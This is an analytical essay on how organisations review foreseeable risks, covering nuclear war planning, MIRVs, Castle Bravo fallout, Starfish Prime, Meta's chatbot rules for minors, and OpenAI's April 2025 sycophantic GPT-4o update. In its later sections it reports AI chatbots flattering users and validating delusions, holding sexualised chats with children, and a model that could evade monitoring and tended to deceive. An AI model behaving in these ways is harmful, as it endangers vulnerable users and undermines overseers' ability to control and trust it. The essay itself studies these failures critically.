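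Eden estimates that mass fire generally does damage two to five times as far out as blast, and so over four to 25 times the area. The ratio in the Manhattan figures appears to be near the bottom of that range or below it. Severe blast damage to strong buildings ends somewhere between 3 and 5.35 miles out, and the fire reaches seven miles at most, so the fire extends 1.3 to 2.3 times as far. The higher ratios presumably apply to tougher targets, which blast destroys only at close range.

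### Zimmerman's objections

The physicist Peter Zimmerman attacked *Whole World on Fire* in a review for *Physics Today* in April 2005. He accused Eden of seeing a conspiracy to hide the effects of fire in what he considered ordinary government work, done in secret by poorly paid people under pressure. He also thought she had picked an example that made blast look weak, and he pointed out that nobody had a reliable way to calculate mass fires before the 1980s.

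The charge about conspiracy was wrong. Eden (2005) replied that she had argued against explaining the omission by the organisations' interests. Lewis wrote that there was no conspiracy, that he would have been part of any that existed, and that his colleagues had lapsed into "group-think". Zimmerman (2005) conceded in reply that perhaps he should not have called the book a diatribe or suggested that Eden saw a conspiracy.

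Zimmerman had also misreported Eden's example as a 100-kiloton bomb at ground level, when it was a 300-kiloton bomb 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. He apologised for the error, but he still had a point, because the explosion was low for a bomb of that power. The height at which a bomb does comparable blast damage grows with the cube root of its power. Eden's bomb was 20 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima, which exploded at about 1,800 feet, so the matching height is 1,800 × ∛20, or roughly 4,900 feet. A lower explosion damages a smaller area by blast, which makes fire look more important by comparison. Brode (2005), in a letter supporting Eden, answered that a low explosion makes sense against the Pentagon because it has vital rooms underground. Eden's example is therefore a realistic attack on that building, but a poor guide to how far blast and fire reach in general.

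The two sides disagreed less about the physics than it seemed. Zimmerman's rule of thumb was that blast dominates up to perhaps 100 kilotons and that larger weapons are mainly useful for starting fires. Eden also says that fire begins to reach significantly farther than blast at about 100 kilotons. If specialists already thought of the largest weapons as incendiaries, it is harder to defend damage tables that left out the fire damage from those weapons.

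Zimmerman was right that planners had no usable method before the 1980s, but Eden set out to explain why they had none. Brode, who spent the first decades of his career working on blast, agreed with Eden that early planning might have been different if fire had received as much effort as blast.

It is less certain how well anyone can predict fire. Brode was defending his own method, and other fire researchers, who modelled the way fire spreads piece by piece, thought firestorms could not be predicted. Eden admits that she chose to treat the science as settled while it was still disputed, and that the physicists who persuaded her could be wrong. A later review by Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, found very large uncertainties even in the physical effects that planners care about most. However, Eden's argument about organisations does not depend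 on accurate fire predictions. Leaving fire out amounts to estimating its damage at zero, and both she and Zimmerman thought that was far too low for a large weapon over a city.

The frame explains the 1950s better than it explains 1991. By then, planners had seen Brode's results and were asking whether the difference was worth the time and cost. Vice Admiral Michael Colley knew about fire damage but thought it made no difference to his task. He told Eden that "fire is gravy", because the attack was already devastating without it.

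Zimmerman also asked why civilian engineers had corrected similar mistakes quickly while the nuclear agencies had not changed in five decades. One reason is probably that engineers have to re-examine their work when a bridge fails or a window breaks. In a review of *Whole World on Fire*, Bakich observes that organisations rarely change their routines when the harm from keeping them is not immediate or obvious. The Castle Bravo test of 1954 made fallout impossible to ignore by contaminating islanders and fishermen, but no test burned down an American city and made fire damage equally obvious.

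### Multiple warheads

The people in charge of multiple-warhead missiles were told in advance what the end state would be. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads and sends each to a different target. According to *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the weapon's early history, the idea arose in the early 1960s, when American planners found that they had more targets than Minuteman missiles. Officials later valued MIRVs because they could overwhelm Soviet missile defences and cost less than building more missiles.

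Reviewers asked whether the weapon would do its job. In November 1964, defence officials told the Navy to include MIRVs in its next submarine missile. They described the change as insurance, but had little discussion with the Navy's missile office about its strategic benefits.

Missiles with several warheads create a problem when both sides have them. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, with one warhead per missile. To attack every enemy silo, a country has to fire its whole force, and some of the warheads will miss. If each missile instead carries eight accurate warheads, 250 missiles can send two warheads at every silo, and the attacker still has 750 missiles left. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis.

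A warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo depends heavily on its accuracy. In one of the case study's calculations, a 50-kiloton warhead that typically misses by an eighth of a mile has a 62% chance of destroying the silo. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, three of them have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.38³) of destroying it.

American officials had worked out the danger before they finished testing. In January 1968, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, warned President Johnson that accurate MIRVs on the Soviet Union's heavy SS-9 missiles could destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos. Historians disagree about where McNamara stood. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, counts him as an opponent of the programme, while the case study calls him a strong supporter. He certainly praised MIRVs in a 1967 interview with *Life* magazine,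 which Krepon quotes in *Why MIRV?*

The first American test took place in August 1968, and the argument became public after Richard Nixon took office in January 1969. In March, Carl Kaysen, a former White House adviser, warned the Senate that the two countries were about to enter a more dangerous arms race. Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon in April to propose a halt to testing. In June, 45 members of Congress issued their own warning.

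The main critic inside the government was Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He proposed that both countries stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defences. His agency forecast that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each SS-9. In June 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, received a memo stating that 400 missiles armed this way could send 3,200 accurate warheads at the Minuteman force. That was about three for each of the 1,054 land-based long-range missiles the United States had. Two of Kissinger's own staff came to favour Smith's proposal.

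Nixon and Kissinger went ahead despite the forecast because they hoped that, in the meantime, MIRVs would restore the nuclear superiority the United States had enjoyed in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and Congress was reluctant to pay for more American ones. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, later wrote that MIRVs had been the only feasible response. A Senate subcommittee had even argued for American MIRVs on the grounds that prudence required the country to assume the Soviets could build them too.

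The two countries also had to agree on a ban before they finished flight tests. Satellites or radar could detect the tests, so each country could check a ban on testing from a distance, but once the tests were finished, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. In April 1970, the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for an immediate suspension of new strategic deployments, but it did not bind the president. According to Kieninger, Nixon offered the Soviets a MIRV ban with on-site inspections that spring because he expected them to refuse. The Soviets proposed a ban that left them free to test. Smith later wrote that a cynic might suspect the two sides of cooperating to keep their MIRVs.

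The United States deployed its first MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974 or 1975. A 1972 treaty had tightly limited missile defences, which removed one of the main arguments for MIRVs, but the Nixon administration did not consider giving up the weapons. The Soviets were soon adding about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles.

In 1974, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, doesn't believe him. He argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that Kissinger and every other key participant knew what would follow. The June 1969 memo supports Krepon, although Kieninger adds that Nixon and Kissinger underestimated how fast the Soviets would catch up.

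Their decision may still have been defensible. Nobody knows whether the Soviets would have accepted Smith's proposal, and William Hyland, who was close to Kissinger, doubted that the White House could have forced a ban through the Pentagon. Hiring fire experts may help planners who leave out fire, but Nixon already had the experts' forecast, so he would probably have learned little from a more thorough review.

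### Meta's rules for chatbots

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, set out what its chatbots could say. Reuters obtained it in August 2025, and Global News carried the story in full as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* (2025). Staff and contractors used the standards when building and training the chatbots. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them.

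The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to compliment a child on being attractive. One example of an acceptable reply was addressed to an eight-year-old. The standards did not allow a chatbot to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. So the reviewers had thought about children and tried to separate acceptable from unacceptable wording.

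They treated other subjects the same way. For instance, when a user asked for a picture of Taylor Swift topless and covering herself with her hands, the chatbot could respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples involving children erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and said such conversations should never have been allowed. The company removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone also acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not explain how several departments came to approve examples that broke its policy, and it declined to release the revised document.

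Internal Meta messages that a New Mexico court made public in January 2026, in a lawsuit brought by the state's attorney general, showed that some staff had objected to the product itself. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved minors' access to chatbot companions after safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, wanted to stop adults from creating romantic companions that posed as minors, according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*. An employee wrote in March 2024 that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" and that the AI group's leaders had refused, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for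 AI chatbots*.

Zuckerberg wrote none of the published messages, so they report his views second-hand. They also show that he wanted to keep sexually explicit chats away from younger teenagers. Meta replied that the state had selected the documents, and that even these showed him giving that instruction and opposing under-18 romantic characters for adults. The remaining disagreement is about romantic companions and parental controls, where safety staff asked for tighter limits than the company adopted. As with MIRVs, people had raised the concern and those in charge went ahead.

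### One reply and months of replies

Another weakness of the content standards was that a reviewer applying them judged one reply at a time. Meta would not have fixed this by deleting the bad examples. Suppose a 14-year-old receives 50 replies a day from a chatbot for six months, or about 9,000 in total. A reviewer could approve every one and still not know whether the child was sleeping less, avoiding friends or relying on the chatbot for comfort.

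A small failure rate also adds up. If one reply in 1,000 breaks the rules, this child will receive about nine replies that do. Meta's rate seems to have been far higher in some categories. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified for New Mexico, cited internal tests in which the chatbots violated the company's policies up to 67% of the time. These tests, too, measured whether the chatbots followed the content rules.

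Some effects appear only over the course of a relationship with a chatbot. Robert Mahari of Stanford University, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), argued that a companion with no needs of its own gives people a distorted relationship, and that lonely adults are vulnerable as well as children. *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025) discusses the death, reported by Reuters, of a man with a cognitive impairment who was trying to travel to meet a chatbot he believed was a real person. A rule against explicit language would not have corrected that belief. Constant flattery and agreement may also be harmful even though one warm reply is not, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025.

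To find out what months of conversation do to a child, a company would have to study children as well as transcripts. It could compare teenagers who use an AI companion with similar teenagers who don't, following both groups over time. The results would be hard to interpret because unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion. The company could partly address this by introducing the product in some places before others. It would also need to examine what happens when the relationship ends. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide (Expansión, *Meta cambia los permisos parentales*, 2026), so any teenager who had become attached to a character lost access to it.

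Meta probably judged its chatbot's replies the way it judged users' posts. It had spent years deciding which posts to remove, and its chatbot standards have the same form, with examples sorted into acceptable and unacceptable. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that a platform that lets a user post troubling material is in a different position from one that produces the material itself. A chatbot also differs from a post because it answers the same child again the next day. No published document shows that Meta borrowed its method from moderating posts, but that would explain why several departments could approve the standards without anyone asking about effects over the following months.

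The New Mexico court did consider long-term effects on children, although mostly from social media. In March 2026, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered it to pay another $567 million. He found that the harm to children spreads beyond the platforms to families, schools and hospitals (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). He compared it to pollution from a factory. The ruling covers the platforms as a whole, so it does not isolate the chatbots' effects. Meta said it would appeal.

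Biedscheid also ordered Meta to prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, but that is still a rule about content. His monthly limit on the time under-18s can spend on the platforms comes closer to addressing cumulative use. Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026) gives the limit as 90 hours, which still allows an average of three hours a day.

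## Precautions sized to the expected result

A review can identify the right hazard and still leave people unprotected if the precautions cover only the expected result. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954, American scientists and officers knew that radioactive fallout could drift onto inhabited islands. They left the islanders at home because their forecast of where it would land looked safe.

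### Castle Bravo

The United States exploded a nuclear device called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected it to release 4 to 8 megatons of energy, with a best estimate of about 6 (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). It released 15 megatons, the most of any American nuclear test.

The usual explanation is that the designers counted the energy from one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, and ignored another, lithium-7, which made up 60% of the lithium. Fast neutrons can split lithium-7 and produce tritium, which then fuses and adds to the explosion. Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, doubts that the designers simply overlooked lithium-7 and thinks they were unsure how well it would burn.

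For safety purposes, the designers had calculated a higher limit than the 6 megatons Wellerstein gives as the maximum prediction. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, an official history, cite a telegram of 18 February that gave the test's scientific leaders an upper limit of about 15 megatons. The policy of the task force running the test was to protect people against the maximum yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had set the distances for aircraft using his own, even higher figure, which may have saved the crews' lives.

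So the task force had already adopted a cautious rule for protecting people. The rule failed to protect the islanders because the fallout forecast also depended on inputs other than yield.

### How the task force forecast the fallout

The only earlier American test of this size was Ivy Mike, which yielded 10.4 megatons in November 1952. Nobody knew how much fallout to expect, so the Navy took the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, aboard a ship for three days. Afterwards, scientists could account for only about 5% of the debris. Many concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere. It could also have fallen into the open sea, and scientists at a meeting in December 1953 acknowledged that no measurement would have detected it there. Planners of the 1954 tests accepted the more reassuring explanation, that the debris had stayed in the stratosphere. For that reason, and because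 budgets were tight, they decided to make every effort to avoid evacuating anyone.

For Bravo, forecasters assumed that the dangerous debris would come from a column 15 miles wide, reaching the stratosphere at about 60,000 feet. Particles typically fell about 5,000 feet an hour, so debris from higher up would take more than 12 hours to land. By then it would have spread out and lost much of its radioactivity.

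The forecasters added safety margins. They counted 12 hours of fallout where experience suggested six, included smaller particles than earlier studies had, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. But none of these margins allowed for a much wider cloud. Harold Plank, who had watched the Mike test from an aircraft, reported in July 1953 that some fallout might have come from the top of its cloud. The test planners accepted that nobody had proved the stratosphere would hold the debris, yet they left debris from that height out of their danger zone, much as the war planners left fire out of their damage tables.

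Bravo's cloud spread to about 100 miles across and dropped coarse pieces of coral reef. Fallout reached the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours. To fall 60,000 feet in that time, a particle must average 12,000 feet an hour, more than twice the assumed speed.

### The last night

Major General Percy Clarkson commanded the task force, and Alvin Graves of Los Alamos was its scientific director. Nine hours before the explosion, forecasters predicted that winds between 20,000 and 55,000 feet would carry debris northeast, clear of the inhabited atolls.

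At the midnight briefing, the officers were less sure about the winds between 5,000 and 15,000 feet, which were light and variable. For their most pessimistic case, they assumed a 10-knot wind from the west at 10,000 feet. The combined winds would then carry debris towards Rongelap and Rongerik, but it would take 12 to 15 hours to get there. They discussed Rongelap specifically and judged that no fallout should reach it. They rated the outlook for Bikini as unfavourable and moved their smaller, slower ships from 30 miles away to 50.

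After a final briefing at 4:30 a.m., Clarkson's command went ahead. He had orders not to fire before 1 March, although the winds on 27 or 28 February would have been somewhat better.

### Who received the fallout

| Place | People | Estimated dose (roentgens) | Evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap | 64 | 130 | 3 March |
| Ailinginae | 18 | 80 | 3 March |
| Rongerik | 28 American servicemen | 78 | 2 March |
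| Utirik | 154 | 17 | 4 March |
| Ailuk | About 401 | 13 | No |

The task force's normal limit for its own members was 3.9 roentgens. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 overexposed island residents, which matches this table only if their count includes the servicemen. People from Rongelap developed skin burns, hair loss and abnormal blood counts. Two ships were available to move everyone on Ailuk, but commanders expected a lifetime dose there of just under 20 roentgens and decided this would cause no medical problems.

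Fallout also hit the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the Fukuryu Maru, which the task force's radar searches had missed. The radio operator died that September. American doctors blamed his treatment, which included dozens of transfusions.

### Yield, wind and the cloud model

Rongelap lay about 40 miles outside the forecast danger zone. Winds at the important heights differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, which Clarkson and Graves considered normal forecasting error. At Rongelap's distance of roughly 125 miles, that moves the edge of the zone by about 22 miles. The cloud's radius was 50 miles instead of 7.5, which moves the edge by more than 42 miles. Of the two errors, only the one about the cloud's size was large enough to bring Rongelap into the zone by itself.

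The high yield made the exposure worse. If the amount of fallout grows in proportion to yield, a 6-megaton Bravo would have given people on Rongelap about 52 roentgens, still 13 times the task force's limit. The true figure might be lower because a smaller explosion makes a narrower cloud. A later 7-megaton test produced a cloud 45 miles wide after ten minutes, compared with Bravo's 75. But a large yield did not always cause a large dose. In May, the 13.5-megaton Yankee test gave Rongelap less than 1% of Bravo's dose. Yankee exploded on a barge in the lagoon, so it lifted less coral, and the winds may also have reduced the dose. Bravo had to be on land because scientists needed nearly a mile of instruments to measure it.

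Kunkle and Ristvet reject several popular accounts:

- Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted. The task force's own scientists never gave that explanation.
- Critics have argued that commanders knew low-level winds would carry fallout to Rongelap. Debris at those heights would have fallen within an hour or two into the trade winds, which blew it back west.
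- Some people believe the exposure was a planned medical experiment. The medical study began a week after the explosion, and the confusion comes from a later addition to a planning document dated 1953.
- An Air Force officer, Norair Lulejian, claimed that simply scaling up a small Nevada test would have revealed the danger. A Navy laboratory had done so months earlier, and its map showed the inhabited atolls outside the hazardous area.

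The two authors worked for Los Alamos and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, so they were hardly neutral. Wellerstein agrees that the exposure was not deliberate, but thinks the disaster was avoidable even with the uncertainty about yield and weather. The strongest evidence for this is the gap in the Mike measurements. Even without knowing how the cloud would behave, the planners could have seen that they had little evidence about where such debris landed.

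### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 (8 July local time), the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. Electrons from an explosion at that height can become trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and form a radiation belt that damages satellites passing through it.

This hazard was also known. The physicist Nicholas Christofilos had suggested in 1957 that a high-altitude explosion could produce such effects, and in 1958 three small tests called Argus created artificial belts that lasted only weeks. In May 1962, the British astronomer Bernard Lovell publicly objected to exploding a much larger bomb near the natural belts, which James Van Allen had discovered. President Kennedy told reporters that month that Van Allen did not expect the test to affect the belts.

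Hoerlin's 1976 review for Los Alamos, *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences*, said that nobody had expected such an intense and long-lived radiation belt. About 15% of the trapped electrons were still there after five and a half months, and 10% after a year.

Earlier tests were a mixed guide. Teak, a megaton-range explosion at 77 kilometres, had trapped very few electrons. Argus had trapped between 2% and 27% of them, depending on their energy and on the estimate. Starfish trapped about 5%, which was within that range, but its bomb was roughly a thousand times as powerful as the Argus bombs. The Argus bombs exploded between 200 and 540 kilometres up, so they were a closer comparison than Teak, and a reviewer could have used them to calculate a worrying upper bound. The reviewer would have had less evidence about how long the belt would last. The densest part of the Starfish belt was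 closer to the Earth than the Argus belts, and electrons there survived from about three months to several years.

Solar cells on two American satellites, Transit 4B and Traac, had lost about 17% of their output in the 236 days before the explosion, and lost another 22% in the next 25 days. Transit 4B stopped transmitting on 2 August and Traac on 12 August. Ariel, a joint British and American satellite, was working only intermittently within days of the explosion.

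Hoerlin counts these three as damaged. Wenaas (1978), in *Spacecraft Charging Effects on Satellites Following Starfish Event*, attributes the early failure of at least four satellites to the explosion. The total depends partly on what counts as damage. The solar observatory OSO 1 lost some power but kept transmitting, and Telstar, launched the day after the explosion, developed a fault that its operators could work around.

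The next shot, Urraca, was to be a smaller bomb at 1,300 kilometres. *Memorandum for the Record* (McCone, 1962), the CIA director's note of a White House meeting on 20 June, recorded that officials would probably drop it because it would extend the tests into August. Kennedy nevertheless approved preparations on 10 July. The government cancelled Urraca before its planned date of about 6 August to avoid damaging more satellites.

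Hoerlin regretted the cancellation, which he blamed on an emotional response from NASA. He argued that Urraca would have added very little to the belt and taught scientists a lot about space. He also complained that researchers at Bell had greatly exaggerated the share of electrons trapped by Starfish, but he dated their claim to September, too late to have affected the decision. Hoerlin may have been right about Urraca's likely effect, but in July 1962 officials had just seen a similar forecast fail, and cancelling the test meant losing some data and the work already done.

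### What covering the upper bound costs

Suppose a test has a 90% chance of spreading contamination 30 miles and a 10% chance of spreading it 100 miles, and a village is 80 miles away. The average spread is 37 miles (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 100). A planner who clears everyone within 40 miles covers both the most likely result and the average, but leaves the village with a 10% chance of contamination.

Clearing the first 40 miles costs $1 million, and evacuating the village costs another $2 million. If fallout reached the village while people were still there, the harm would be equivalent to $100 million.

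| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 40 miles | $1 million | $10 million | $11 million |
| Evacuate the village as well | $3 million | None | $3 million |

The evacuation is worth its extra $2 million if the chance of the larger spread is above 2%. If it cost an extra $20 million, the chance would have to be above 20%, and by this calculation the planner would do better to leave the village in place. A reviewer therefore needs to know how likely the bad result is, how much harm it could do and how much the extra precaution costs. The calculation also ignores the fact that the organisation pays for the evacuation while the villagers suffer the contamination.

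Evacuating Rongelap and Ailinginae before Bravo would have meant moving 82 people for a few days, as the Navy had done with the people of Ujelang. Only one earlier test had been that large, and most of its debris had not been accounted for, so nobody had good grounds for putting the chance of a serious forecasting error below a few per cent. Evacuation had its own dangers, and moving only the nearest communities would have left out Utirik, more than 300 miles away.

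Smaller precautions were also available. In December 1953, Clarkson warned the Navy's Pacific command of a remote possibility that fallout would reach populated atolls. The command declined to keep ships ready solely for evacuation and turned down an offer of badges to record the islanders' doses. The task force planned to use its own security ships if necessary. The ships finished evacuating Rongelap more than two days after the explosion.

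### When an AI company cannot rule out a capability

An AI company can't be certain what a model can do. It can wait until tests demonstrate a dangerous capability before it adds safeguards, or it can add them once tests no longer rule the capability out. Under the first approach, a company that thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could help someone cause a catastrophe can carry on as though the chance were zero.

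Anthropic used the second rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In testing earlier models, the company had clearly ruled out that they crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It could not clearly rule this out for Opus 4, so it added stronger filters and tighter security against theft of the model, even though it had not established that the model crossed the threshold.

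OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, which sounds more like the first rule. In practice, the company has also strengthened safeguards before it was sure a model had reached one, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. It announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and more than three weeks later it published its conclusion that the model had that capability. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before strengthening its safeguards, it could have spent those weeks developing a Critical model without the protections its own rules require.

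This kind of caution delayed Astra's development and made most defenders wait for advanced cyber functions that could have helped them find flaws in their own software. Filters against weapons work can also block legitimate biologists. As models improve, companies will be able to rule out fewer risks, and a company that accepts these drawbacks for every model will be tempted to lower its standard for ruling a risk out. It can make the standard harder to lower by deciding before the tests how much doubt is enough to require safeguards.

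A company can also be cautious about a model but optimistic about its safeguards. Bravo's planners allowed for the largest yield but relied on their best guess about the cloud. In July, OpenAI underestimated its own models when it trusted a sandbox to hold them, and in September it knew that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when told to. Reviewers of such a model need upper bounds on both what it can do and how often the monitors could fail.

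## What pre-release tests can and cannot show

A model can pass its pre-release tests and still do harm. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used by default. Before launch, the update had scored well in tests, and the users who tried it had liked it. But it flattered people, fed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

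Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the company's review step by step.

### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI starts from a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals score each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Separate signals may reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

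The April update to ChatGPT combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

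A small shift in the weights given to reward signals can reverse which reply a model learns to prefer. In a hypothetical example, the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores the honest reply 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If the primary signal has 60% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.68. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

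The danger of training models on human approval was already publicly known. A 2023 Anthropic study, cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), found that models trained to predict human preferences sometimes favour a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

### What the tests measured

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared inputs before real users have it. These covered mathematics, coding, personality and overall usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Separate safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly looked for harm that malicious users might do with the model's help. They also covered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. A person who wants praise for a bad business plan is not malicious, and a reply that praises the plan would pass most of these tests.

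OpenAI next ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old, and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired replies, and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers had tested a handful of candidates this way. The winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

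HH's win in the A/B test was little evidence of whether it was sycophantic. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted thumbs-up ratings in the test, so the test partly measured whether the training had worked. It could not show whether the ratings were a good thing to train on. An A/B test also measures only the difference between two versions. GG, the version HH was meant to replace, was sycophantic too, and the test would not have detected any fault the two shared.

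OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the update felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told The New York Times that the team had found the update off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If these accounts are right, staff had identified sycophancy as a concern before the launch.

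### Why no sycophancy test existed

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's published rules prohibited its models from being sycophantic. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. But the release review did not yet include any of this work, so the company had no test that could show whether a new model followed the rule against sycophancy.

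Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI was already working on such tests and Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions that OpenAI could have used. Public tests of this kind mainly check whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's stated opinions, so they might have missed some of the extravagant praise. They would still have let the reviewers measure behaviour they were otherwise judging by impression.

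### A good score against a bad feeling

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well.

Managers could compare the user data with figures for the previous version. The testers had no score, and OpenAI had not set a level of tester unease that would stop a launch. But the testers' doubt may have been better evidence than the user data. Suppose reviewers start out thinking there is a 10% chance that an update is badly sycophantic. Suppose also that, because users like flattery, a sycophantic update wins its A/B test 90% of the time, while a good update wins 80% of the time. A win then raises the chance of sycophancy only to 11%. Now suppose testers call a sycophantic update "off" 60% of the time and a good one 15% of the time. If they call this update "off",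 the chance rises from 11% to 33%.

These figures are invented, and real testers' complaints may be less reliable. A company that had issued five major updates in a year could not have stopped for every complaint about tone, but it could have waited a few days and measured what was bothering the testers. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, his commentary on OpenAI's post, the programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was giving automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the judgement of people who had used the model.

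OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let behaviour problems block future launches. In September 2026, it dropped the debut of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual conference because the model too often departed from its instructions and tended to deceive, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows who approved the April 2025 update. Users noticed its faults and complained at once. When one jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

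### Who was harmed, and by which version

Some replies that users posted were more worrying than the one about cereal. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI accepted that such behaviour raised safety concerns, including about mental health.

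But several of the best-known injuries happened before or after the few days when the update was live:

- Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, attempted suicide on 28 March 2025, four weeks before the update. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o had spent weeks encouraging his belief that he was Jesus Christ.
- Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on 11 April, two weeks before the update. His parents allege that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025) reports.
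- Allan Brooks, a Canadian entrepreneur, says that ChatGPT drew him into delusions in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. His complaint, also from Tech Justice Law (2025), states that he had no earlier mental illness.

Lines's lawyers quote OpenAI as admitting that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The remark comes from OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and describes the April update, not the version Lines had used. Florida's attorney general, who sued in June 2026, applies the same remark to GPT-4o as a whole, according to PPC Land.

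The wider accusation may still be right. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Those updates included GG, the late-March version that the company had just restored. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Withdrawing HH therefore removed the worst version but left hundreds of millions of people with another sycophantic one. In March, Altman had also received a run of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, and he asked colleagues to look into them.

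The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The newspaper did not link these cases to the April update, and they cannot show how common such crises are or how many would have happened anyway.

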